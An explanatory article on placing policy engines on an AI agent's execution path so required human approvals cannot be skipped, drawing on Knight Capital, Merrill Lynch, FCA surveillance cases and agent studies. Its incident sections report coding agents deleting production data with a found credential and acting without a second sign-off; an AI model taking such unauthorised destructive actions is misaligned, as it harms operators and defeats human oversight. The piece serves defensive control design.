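# Policy engines outside an AI agent's execution path, and how required human reviews get skipped

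## What a policy engine does and where it must sit

A policy engine is software that takes a proposed action and facts about its context, and returns a verdict of allow, deny or require approval. Organisations have long used these engines to decide which employees or programs may open which files. They now also apply them to AI agents, systems in which a language model or other program chooses actions and software carries them out. The engine only returns a verdict, so another component must request it before the action takes effect and then enforce it. Without that connection, an agent can act before any human has seen the proposed action, even if the company has written a sound rule requiring human review and loaded it into a working engine.

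### From observation to outside effect

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes how an agent runs. At each step, the language model receives the conversation history and produces either a text reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (send an email, place an order) and fills in its arguments. Software then runs the tool and adds the result to the history, which the model uses for its next step.

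A tool call is only a proposal, and nothing outside the system changes until other software acts on it. In a trading agent, one component may parse the model's output, another may format the order, and a third may send it to a broker. The components an action passes through make up its execution path. A check can prevent the action only if it sits on that path.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use "execution path" in a different sense, to mean the series of steps an agent takes on a task. "Path so far" is a safer name for the steps already completed. They point out that the model picks each step as it goes, that two runs of the same task can differ, and that a run may last a handful of steps or thousands. Nobody can read an agent's actions in advance, as one might read an ordinary script, so a rule about particular actions needs a check while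 the agent is running.

### Writing, evaluating and enforcing a rule

NIST, the US standards institute, has separate terms for a rule, the component that evaluates it against each proposed action, and the component that carries out the result. A policy is a statement of correct behaviour, and a "policy decision point" computes decisions by evaluating the policies that apply. NIST's glossary entry *PEP* defines a "policy enforcement point" as the component that enforces those decisions when a request comes in. The policy engine is the decision point, and the enforcement point requests its verdict and then holds, blocks or releases the action.

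Products that fill these roles also tend to separate decisions from enforcement. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* explains that the open-source engine decouples the two, and that developers are responsible for having their own software query it when a decision is needed. Kaptein and colleagues, by contrast, use the name "Policy Engine" for a larger component that also intercepts actions and intervenes in them. That design is reasonable, but using one name for both jobs makes it easy to overlook the connection between them.

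In a trading firm, these jobs may well fall to different people. Compliance staff write the rule, a platform team runs the engine, and the developers of the order software decide whether that software queries the engine. The firm can therefore lack the control it believes it has even when the first two groups do their work perfectly.

### One order, two systems

Suppose a firm runs a trading agent under a single rule: any order worth more than $250,000 must wait until a named risk officer approves it. The agent decides to buy 4,000 shares at $80 each, an order worth $320,000. In a correctly connected system, the order travels like this:

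1. The model produces a tool call with the ticker, the side (buy), the quantity (4,000) and the limit price ($80).
2. The enforcement point, which stands in front of the component that sends orders, receives the call and passes its details to the policy engine.
3. The engine multiplies quantity by price, compares $320,000 with the $250,000 threshold and returns "require approval".
4. The enforcement point stores the order and shows it to the risk officer. The broker has received nothing.
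5. The officer approves. The enforcement point releases the stored order, unaltered, and writes a decision record that ties this order to the rule version, the verdict and the officer's approval.

A second firm has the same engine and the same version of the rule, but its order sender accepts tool calls straight from the agent's software and transmits them without querying the engine. The $320,000 order goes to the broker at once, and the risk officer learns of it from the day's trade report, if at all. The engine raises no alarm because it received no query. Its log has no entry for the order, so it looks the same as on a day without large orders. A tester who enters the order's details into the engine by hand will get the right answer, "require approval", and may wrongly conclude that the control works. The trading firm Knight Capital had limits in much the same position in 2012. In a close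 variant, the order sender queries the engine and records the verdict but transmits the order anyway, so the log contains a correct verdict for an order that nobody approved.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied tool-using agents in environments where a tool runs any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids. With a low-cost model, 78% of the observed failures left the data in a wrong state without any error from the tool. The paper tested fixed checks that ran directly before each write, read the proposed call and the current database, and could refuse the write. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 of 50 tasks where a check fired. On the other 24 tasks, the change was not distinguishable from zero, as one would expect if the checks caused the improvement.

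### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer, recommended such a check. Its "reference monitor" would compare every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. The report set three requirements for this mechanism.

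- The system must invoke the monitor every time.
- No program may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If programs can alter the monitor, its checks are worthless. If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can establish that it works in all cases or that the system always invokes it. Anderson argued that when a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The second firm's order sender can transmit without a verdict, so by the same reasoning the whole order sender, including its settings and bugs, is part of the approval control, though nobody has ever examined it as one.

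Anderson gave a real example, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. The supervisor itself was far too large to verify as a reference monitor, since it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

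Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For the trading agent, this means that an order the software resends after a crash, or one a technician enters from a maintenance console, needs the same check as a new order.

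They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, intercepts the requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system, stores certain verdicts, and reuses them when an identical request recurs in the same run. That may be sensible when an agent reads the same file twice. But a second order for 4,000 shares at $80 is another $320,000 trade, so it needs its own approval even if it is identical to the first.

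Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that missing checks survive for so long because people don't normally use the improper routes and so don't notice that they are open. They advised designers to refuse by default and grant permission explicitly, because a mistake in such a design tends to block legitimate work, which people report quickly. The second firm's order sender transmits orders without requiring a release from the enforcement point, so a forgotten connection doesn't interrupt trading. If the sender required one, a forgotten connection would stop all trading, and someone would fix it the same morning.

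Anderson was worried about malicious users, whereas the gaps in the trading example are accidents. The requirement to invoke the check every time still applies, since one unchecked route is enough for an accident. But designers now put the monitor in different places. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts it at the boundary where an agent invokes its tools. *AgentBouncer* sits lower, at the operating system's kernel, where it can also catch what a program does after a tool has started it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, wants checks at seven points of the agent's loop, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Earlier checks may catch a bad plan sooner, but ensuring that no large order leaves without approval requires a check at a point that every order has to cross.

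Even a well-placed monitor depends on the system around it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, assumes that all relevant sends and writes pass through the monitored points, that nobody can modify the monitor or the code that dispatches the calls, and that the agent cannot issue approvals itself. It adds that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, wherever the monitor is placed.

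### A policy as a function of four inputs

Kaptein and colleagues give a precise account of what the engine computes. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is the organisational state, meaning facts that no single agent's history contains. The output is the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute the same result. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. The $250,000 rule returns 1 if s is an order worth more than that amount and the named officer has not approved it, and 0 otherwise.

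The extra inputs matter when an agent splits an order. Two purchases of 2,000 shares at $80 come to $160,000 each, and a rule that uses only s will pass both, while a rule that also uses P can add them up. If two agents each place one half, neither agent's path contains the total, so the rule needs Σ. Tallam makes the related complaint that existing engines evaluate each request by itself and can output only yes or no, with no option to hold a request for a person.

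When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs π₁, π₂, … into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability of at least one violation. If any policy returns 1, the score is 1. A separate decision function then applies thresholds chosen by the organisation to pass, block, or "steer" the action, which includes pausing it for human approval. Even a correct evaluation therefore pauses an action only if someone has configured the decision function to do so.

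The paper's example approval policy, read literally, would let the officer's approval of one order clear every later order in the same task. For high-risk agents, the policy returns 1 if the proposed action s is external and no human approval appears in P, and the design's summary of P can reduce approval to a yes-or-no flag. The policy has to check for an approval of s itself.

### Voluntary and enforced compliance

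Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine itself and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every proposed action must pass through the engine before it runs. They hold that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees.

The difference between a voluntary check and an enforced one can be a few lines of code. If the trading agent has one tool that checks an order and another that places it, an instruction to use the checking tool first makes the check voluntary. The check is enforced, at least for orders that go through the tool, when the order-placing tool itself queries the policy engine and transmits an order only after a releasing verdict. An agent that can write and run code and reach the broker's interface directly can still bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues concede this, and call enforcement an assumption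 about the environment rather than a proven property.

These categories are easy to confuse, as the authors' own software shows. Two of the paper's three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine, and the paper describes agents that "call the engine before each step" and wait for its decision. The paper classes this as checking before execution, which it equates with enforcement. But by its own definition, the check is enforced only if the action cannot run without the call, and the description does not make clear whether that is the case.

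An engine that reads logs after an action has run can raise an alert but cannot prevent the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, lists review after execution as one common pattern of human oversight, alongside approval before each consequential action and automatic halts when the software detects a specific risk. If review comes after execution, the officer inspects a $320,000 purchase that the firm has already made.

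Compliance with a prompt is voluntary, and Kaptein and colleagues do not count prompts as policies. An instruction such as "never place an order above $250,000 without approval" changes the model's input, which makes some actions less likely, but it cannot block the order if the model proposes it anyway.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested office agents on 115 email, calendar and ticket tasks, with and without a prompt that told them to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user had not named. For three models, the prompt cut the share of runs with unauthorised writes by 52% to 71%, but 5% to 12% of runs still contained one, and task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Newer models may well do better, but a lower rate would still leave some unauthorised writes.

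Putting policy text in a prompt can also make a model break the rules more often. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents from a financial-sector organisation. Adding the same policy text made one model break the rules less often and the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, break them considerably more often. A fixed rule checker then removed 466 actions that needed approval and lacked it. The models executed nothing, so the result concerns only what models propose, which is all a prompt can influence in any case.

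### Four conditions for a required review

The risk officer's review of the $320,000 order can take place only if four things are true. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others, and the tester who queried the engine by hand mistakenly assumed it did.

1. The order reaches the check. Whatever route it takes to the broker, a component on that route requests a verdict first.
2. The rule matches the order. The engine needs the right facts as well as the right threshold: a market order carries no price, so the engine cannot compute its value without a current quote. Wu and Gong found that a checker which read only the content of messages judged 68.8% of agent runs correctly, against 93.0% for one that could also consult the organisation's records.
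3. The verdict holds the order. "Require approval" has to keep the order from the broker until a decision arrives, including when the officer is slow to answer or the engine is down.
4. An authorised person decides on that same order. The approval has to come from the officer and not from the agent, and it has to apply to these 4,000 shares at this price, with no change between the decision and the release.

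The conditions guarantee that a review happens, but not that it is careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent and then answered its permission requests. The agent took 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

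## Limits that the order-sending system never consulted

An order reaches the broker without a required review if there is no check on its route. Such routes tend to appear when developers build, move or reuse order-sending software without connecting it to the policy engine, and rarely come from a decision to drop a check.

### How an order misses the check

In the simplest case, the rule is written only in the agent's prompt, which cannot block an order, or in a document such as the firm's compliance manual. Staff who know the manual can believe for years that a program enforces it.

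A check can also run too early. Suppose the enforcement point releases an order for 1,000 shares at $80 because an $80,000 purchase needs no approval. A later component then converts the order into the broker's format. If the broker counts in lots of 100 and the component copies the number unchanged, the firm buys 100,000 shares for $8 million. The engine's log contains a correct decision about the 1,000-share order, which the broker never received. The same thing can happen wherever software splits, resizes, reprices or repeats orders after the check.

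Orders may also reach the broker from programs other than the agent. Many systems have a retry worker, a background program that resends an order when the broker does not acknowledge it in time. If the worker has its own queue and broker credentials, it can send orders without going through the enforcement point. A scheduled job that rebalances the portfolio each evening can do the same, particularly if its developers wrote it before the firm had an approval rule. A tester who sends a large order through the agent will see the enforcement point hold it, but won't find out whether either of these programs bypasses it.

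Some firms exempt certain orders from their checks on purpose. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists faults in brokers' controls in its *Market Access Rule*. One is leaving certain order types, such as limit-on-close orders, out of pre-trade price checks that may work perfectly for every other type. A limit-on-close order trades only at the market's closing price, and only if that price is within a stated limit.

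A forgotten credential can also let an agent get around controls. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used an access token it had found, which the company had not realised allowed deletions at its hosting provider. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge advises caution because some details come from the chatbot's own account of its actions.

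Finally, a firm may rely on a monitor that reads trades only after execution, when it is too late to block them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One morning in 2012, its order router bought and sold billions of dollars of stock that nobody had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in detail. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

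The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the parent. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had once done this for some orders. A counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full, but nobody noticed because nobody was using it.

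In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new retail-order programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that used to switch on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, so that "yes" would start only the new function. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, where the flag still started Power Peg.

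No second technician reviewed the installation. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review, so it did not skip a required one. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event.

From about 8:01 that morning, some pre-market orders caused an internal system to send a group of staff automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

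When the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession because it could not count the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes for 212 parent orders, all of them small retail orders. The child orders produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. (The press release from the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the SEC's order gives it as the number of executions.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of $3.15 billion, and it lost over $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price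 moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

While SMARS was still sending orders, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had Power Peg on them and further parent orders started it there as well. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

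### Where Knight's controls sat

Knight did have controls. The trouble was where they sat and what they could act on.

| Control | Where it sat | Why it did not stop the child orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders in the customer interface, the order management system and the system for filling orders internally | Before SMARS | SMARS created the child orders afterwards |
| Price cap of 9.5% above the best offer or below the best bid | On the parent order, as SMARS received it | It limited price and not repetition, and did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, such as the 212 |
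| Position limits for some trading groups | On those groups' holdings | They ignored orders still outstanding, and no firm-wide capital limit could block orders |
| $2 million limit on the "33 Account" | On an account for trades that Knight could not match to an order | Knight had linked the account to no automated control on its overall exposure |
| PMON, the main risk monitor | After execution | It could not stop orders and relied on people watching it |

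The 212 parent orders were ordinary, so even a perfect check before the SMARS router would have passed them. The router then generated the faulty orders, and Knight had no adequate check on them between the router and the market.

The limit on Knight's 33 Account is the closest match to a rule in a policy engine that the order-sending system never queries. Knight had set a sensible limit but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The account held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, so the surplus trades went there. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

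Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly work out where these came from. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know the $2 million figure already to recognise a breach. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. Better software would have alerted them sooner, but someone would still have had to stop the router by hand while about 1,500 trades went through every second.

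Whether a check at the router's exit would have been enough depends on the check. The executions averaged about 100 shares each, so a rule that looked at one child order at a time, like the $250,000 approval rule, would probably have let nearly all of them through. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. An aggregate capital limit would also have worked if it could block orders. Knight already had a similar control elsewhere. The SEC mentions an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but nothing similar covered the router.

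### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Brokers already had a legal duty to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that give their customers such access.

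The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, requires financial controls that prevent the entry of two kinds of orders. The first is any order that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The second is an erroneous order, which the controls must recognise by price or size, considering orders singly or together over a short period, or by signs that it duplicates another. The controls must reject both kinds of orders, which a monitor like PMON cannot do. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of executed trades, but these reports supplement the controls on entry.

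The wording does not specify where in the software the check must run. The SEC identified a point in the Knight case, when it faulted the firm for lacking adequate controls "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". SMARS's main job was to turn one order into many, so a control placed before it could not limit the damage from errors inside it. By the same reasoning, a check on an agent's orders belongs after the last component that can change or multiply them.

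The broker must also keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control". After due diligence and by written contract, it may assign specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. FINRA has found firms that used vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and firms that relied on a trading venue alone to set their financial thresholds. Knight had its own controls but had put them in the wrong places, and the SEC did not charge it under this part of the rule.

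At least once a year, the broker must review its market access business to make sure that the controls are effective, following written procedures and documenting the result. The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Knight reviewed its controls, but the reviews failed to identify missing ones. Its first assessment, before the rule took effect in July 2011, consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended. Such a list could not reveal a missing check. The participants did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order, and they concluded that Knight complied. Later reviews had the same weakness. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

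The reviewers also relied on an incomplete written description of Knight's controls. At first it left out the Electronic Trading Group, a significant source of Knight's orders. It also left out the Lead Market Making desk until July 2012, although that desk had already had several erroneous trades. Staff had to spend considerable time finding and correcting such gaps before they could evaluate the controls.

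The same desk had an earlier accident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, it kept using test data to generate live price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs to one system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders with nothing to stop them.

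In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule requires certification that the controls themselves comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were compliant. The correct wording would not have protected Knight either, because the controls did not comply and the certificate would have been false.

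The SEC found that Knight had breached the rule in these respects:

- It had no adequate controls against erroneous orders immediately before they went to the market, and no firm-wide capital thresholds that could block orders.
- Its written description of its controls was inadequate, and it lacked sufficient procedures for installing code, managing unused code and responding to incidents.
- Its reviews were inadequate and its chief executive's certificate was defective.

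Knight also broke short-selling rules, because many of the runaway orders were short sales that it had not marked as such or arranged to borrow shares for. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, whether firm-wide capital limits were automatically linked to order entry.

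These requirements are still in force. In June 2026, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed repealing two rules on how stock markets treat each other's prices. The proposal would therefore narrow an exception in Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that route orders on behalf of an exchange, but it would not change the paragraphs on rejecting orders, exclusive control, annual review and certification. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that the changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

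The rule would not by itself protect the firm with the trading agent, because the duty to reject orders falls on the firm's broker. A $320,000 purchase may be well within the credit limit that the broker has set for the firm, and the broker has no reason to know that a risk officer was supposed to approve it. The rule also does not mention human approval of individual large orders. If the firm wants that review, it has to put the check in its own execution path.

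### An agent with an engineer's permissions

SMARS ran fixed code, but an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, involved an AI agent and a second sign-off that engineers there would normally have needed. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how important the agent was, but they agree on much of the rest.

GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* compares the newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

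In the original article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, though they normally would.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". An engineer's role (the set of permissions attached to an account) was broader than the company had expected. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson also confirmed the outage to Reuters.

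The claim about the missing sign-off comes from the employees who spoke to the Financial Times. It is consistent with Amazon's response, which was to introduce "mandatory peer review for production access" afterwards (production means the live systems that customers use). That suggests nothing on this route had previously blocked actions that lacked a second person's approval.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is probably true, and it is a fair defence of Kiro, but not of the approval process. If an engineer with that role could change a live system alone, the second sign-off depended on the engineer remembering to ask for it. An engineer about to delete a live environment may well ask a colleague first, out of habit. An agent running under the engineer's account has the same permissions but may not stop to ask.

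Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. That request goes to the person using the tool, so it might have given the engineer a chance to stop the deletion, but it would not have brought in a second person.

The December outage is the only one of Amazon's reported incidents that clearly belongs here. The Financial Times described a second incident, but Amazon said it did not affect AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's account of a later series of outages on its retail site. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that in it an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person made that change, so the agent's permissions were not the problem.

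Amazon does not explain in its statement how it enforces its new peer review. If the component that changes live systems rejects any change that lacks a second person's recorded approval, an over-broad role can no longer bypass the review through that component. If the requirement is instead a setting on each role, one more misconfigured role could let an agent act alone again.

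## Rules that are evaluated but cannot trigger

An order can pass through the policy engine and still go out without the review the firm requires. The engine may return "allow" because its rule can never match such an order, or it may return an adverse verdict that has no effect. Both faults are harder to spot than an order that bypasses the engine, which anyone can find by comparing the engine's log with the broker's records. With these faults the log is complete, and a reader may take that as proof that the control works.

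### Conditions that are never true

Suppose the firm writes its approval rule as `order_value > 250000`. The agent proposes the $320,000 purchase, but the order software reports values in thousands of dollars, so the engine receives 320. The condition is false, and the engine allows the order. The rule would apply only to orders above $250 million. Each team's tests pass, because compliance staff test the rule with 320000 and the developers check that their software converts $320,000 to 320.

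If the software reported cents instead, the engine would receive 32,000,000, and the rule would hold every order above $2,500. Traders would soon complain, so a units mistake goes uncorrected only when it makes the rule too lenient.

Rules often don't state their units. AWS's *policy integration*, a code sample for an agent that handles refunds, permits a refund when `context.input.amount < 500`. The 500 could mean dollars or cents, depending on what the refund tool sends.

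*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a stricter approach for agents that spend cryptocurrency. Each limit applies to one asset and is stated in that asset's smallest unit. The checking software reads the amount from the transaction it is about to sign and ignores any figure the agent declares. A payment in an asset with no stated limit does not pass, and a transaction the software cannot parse goes to a human. The drawback is that no combined cap applies across assets, so an agent with a $250,000 limit in each of two dollar-pegged tokens can spend $500,000.

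Applying a single dollar limit to token amounts requires converting them to dollars. Chainlink's *Policy Management*, which documents a system for checking blockchain transactions, describes an optional component that multiplies a token amount by a market price before the rule runs. The rule's result therefore also depends on that price.

A missing field can disable a rule. In Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS uses in its policy engine for agents, each rule either permits or forbids requests. If a rule needs a field that the request lacks, evaluating the rule causes an error and Cedar skips it. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the trading firm would write its approval requirement as a rule that forbids orders above $250,000 unless the officer has approved them. A second, general rule would permit the agent to trade. If the agent proposes a market order, which carries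 no price, and the order software leaves out `order_value`, Cedar skips the first rule and allows the order under the second.

The blog One Cloud Please gives an example that is even easier to overlook. A rule forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless a field shows that the caller is on the administrators' network. For outside callers, the software omits the field instead of setting it to false, so the rule ends in an error for exactly the callers it should stop. The trading firm could make the same mistake with approvals. If its software adds an `approved` field only after the officer approves an order, Cedar will skip the prohibition for every unapproved large order.

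If the firm instead writes the limit as a permission, such as "permit orders of $250,000 or less", Cedar denies an order whose value is missing, unless another, broader rule permits it. Cedar skips the permission when the value is missing, and it denies anything that no rule permits.

A rule may also cover the wrong instruments. If it applies to orders where `asset_class == "stock"` but the order software labels them "equity", it never matches. A correct rule can also become too narrow when the business changes. If the rule covers shares and the agent later begins to trade options on those shares, the option orders reach the engine but no rule applies to them.

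A firm can check rules before loading them against a schema, which describes the fields and types that requests contain. Cedar's validator catches misspelt names, comparisons between text and numbers, and some conditions that can never be true. Its developers have proved in the Lean proof checker that validated rules avoid most kinds of evaluation error if requests follow the schema. But the engine does not repeat this validation when a request arrives, so a rule will still fail if the order software drops a field it requires. This kind of schema also cannot catch the confusion between 320 and 320,000, since both are whole numbers, or between "stock" and "equity" if the field accepts any text.

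The correct rule may exist in a version that the engine is not using. Suppose compliance staff lower the threshold from $500,000 to $250,000 and save the change as version 8. If the engine is still running version 7, it will allow a $320,000 order, even though the editor shows the new threshold. Expiry dates cause a similar problem, because the engine stops enforcing a prohibition once it expires.

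### Merrill Lynch's limits

A threshold can have the right units and fields and still be higher than any order the firm would send, even by mistake. The brokerage Merrill Lynch settled charges over such limits in September 2016, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm had applied a limit of 5 million shares per order to a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so the control would have blocked only orders larger than 63 days of normal trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began.

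These limits could stop an order, unlike Knight's limit on its 33 Account. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal blog's summary of the case, calls them hard blocks. In July 2011, most orders from the business that served institutional investors were subject to a limit of $250 million and a separate limit of 5 million to 25 million shares. Other units had similar controls.

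The orders that disrupted the market were much smaller. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. The order was less than 8% of even a 5-million-share limit.

Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes another case, from the following month. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, about 12% of the stock's average daily volume. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck and entered another for 150,000 shares, telling an algorithm to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01. At the starting price, the first order was worth about $36 million, roughly a seventh of $250 million.

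Lower size limits would have helped, although the order size was not always wrong. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once, instead of spreading it over the day as the customer wanted, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The exchanges found that some desks' size limits were too high to work without additional controls. Some desks had also missed the rule's deadline for introducing a check that rejected orders priced far from the current quote.

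Merrill had plenty of warning, since it filed more than 200 "clearly erroneous" petitions between July 2011 and October 2014. In these petitions, a broker asks an exchange to review trades made at obviously wrong prices. Yet Merrill's periodic reviews found that the controls were functioning as expected. SEC Actions explains that the reviewers never considered whether limits that high were effective. They checked only that the existing controls worked as configured, whereas Knight's reviews had missed controls that were absent.

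A firm with a trading agent can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the agent's orders are normally worth about $10,000, a faulty order for $200,000 still falls below the $250,000 threshold. The firm might reasonably decide to tolerate a mistake of that size, but it can do so only after comparing the threshold with the orders the agent actually places.

### Alerts that could not fire

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has described similar faults in market-abuse surveillance software. The software searches a firm's orders and trades for signs of offences such as insider dealing and alerts staff, who may then report a case to the regulator. It generally runs after the trade, so, like Knight's risk monitor, it cannot replace a pre-trade control. But surveillance and pre-trade controls both depend on rules and data, and either can fail when a rule contains a condition that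 can never be true.

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) gives three anonymous examples. In one, Firm A bought a surveillance system whose insider-dealing alert required both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the second condition was false for every trade, and the system produced no such alerts for more than three years. The firm found out only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

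Firm B's alert was supposed to fire when the price of a corporate bond moved sharply within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding error, it fired only if the firm had also traded the bond on the day of the move. This made no difference for bonds the firm traded daily, but if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, no alert would appear unless the firm also traded the bond that Wednesday. The system still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, and staff took this as evidence that it worked. Compliance staff discovered the error years later, when the trading desk raised a concern and they found no matching alert.

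At Firm C, some clients sent orders straight to a trading venue, and for several years the data on those orders never reached the surveillance system. Data on other orders did reach it and generated alerts as usual. Similarly, a long record of orders that an approval rule has correctly held is little evidence that the rule would work for the kinds of order it has never held.

The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested one type of surveillance model in 2023. About half concentrated on calibration, meaning the choice of thresholds and other settings. Merrill needed calibration, but it would not have helped Firm A, because no price threshold can make up for a missing news feed.

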